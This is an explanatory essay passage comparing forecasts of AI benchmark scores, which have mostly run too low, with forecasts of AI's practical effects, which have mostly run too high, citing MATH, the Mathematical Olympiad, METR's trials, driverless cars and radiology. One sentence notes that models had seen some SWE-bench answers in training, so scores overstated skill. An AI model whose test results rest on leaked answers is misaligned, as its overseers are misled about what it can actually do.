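Recent forecasts of test scores have tended to be too low. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best system reached 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert expected a system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026, the institute reported that, judging by recent benchmark results,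 its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

These forecasts are good evidence because people recorded them in advance and the outcomes were clear. But a score can rise for reasons other than ability. For example, models had seen some of SWE-bench's answers during training, so a forecaster could have judged their skill correctly and still predicted too low a score.

Most of the forecasts in this history overestimated AI's effects in practice. Most predicted dates for driverless cars were too early, and the programmers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial assuming that language models would more than double the share of beginners who completed the core tasks, but found no such increase. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training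 radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did become very good at reading some kinds of image, but hospitals still employ radiologists and don't have enough of them.

This evidence is weaker because journalists remember bold forecasts, and only a few studies recorded what people expected before measuring what happened. Some predictions were also too pessimistic. Lighthill thought handwriting recognition was out of reach, and Brooks did not expect a driverless taxi service like Waymo's before 2032.

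People can underestimate an AI system's benchmark score and still overestimate how useful it will be. Suppose a manager expects a coding agent to pass the tests on 60% of a project's repairs, and expects maintainers to accept 90% of the repairs that pass. He would plan for 54 usable repairs out of 100. If the agent passes 80% but maintainers accept only half of those, roughly the share METR found for models up to 2025, he will get 40.

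Forecasts also go wrong because people take time to adopt a working system. Brooks has seen factories still running software from 1990 because it does its job and replacing it would be expensive. Narayanan cites the forty years electric power took to replace steam in factories, where the supporting infrastructure did not yet exist. Such delays can be much shorter when a company adopts software it makes itself, as when Anthropic uses Claude to write its own code.
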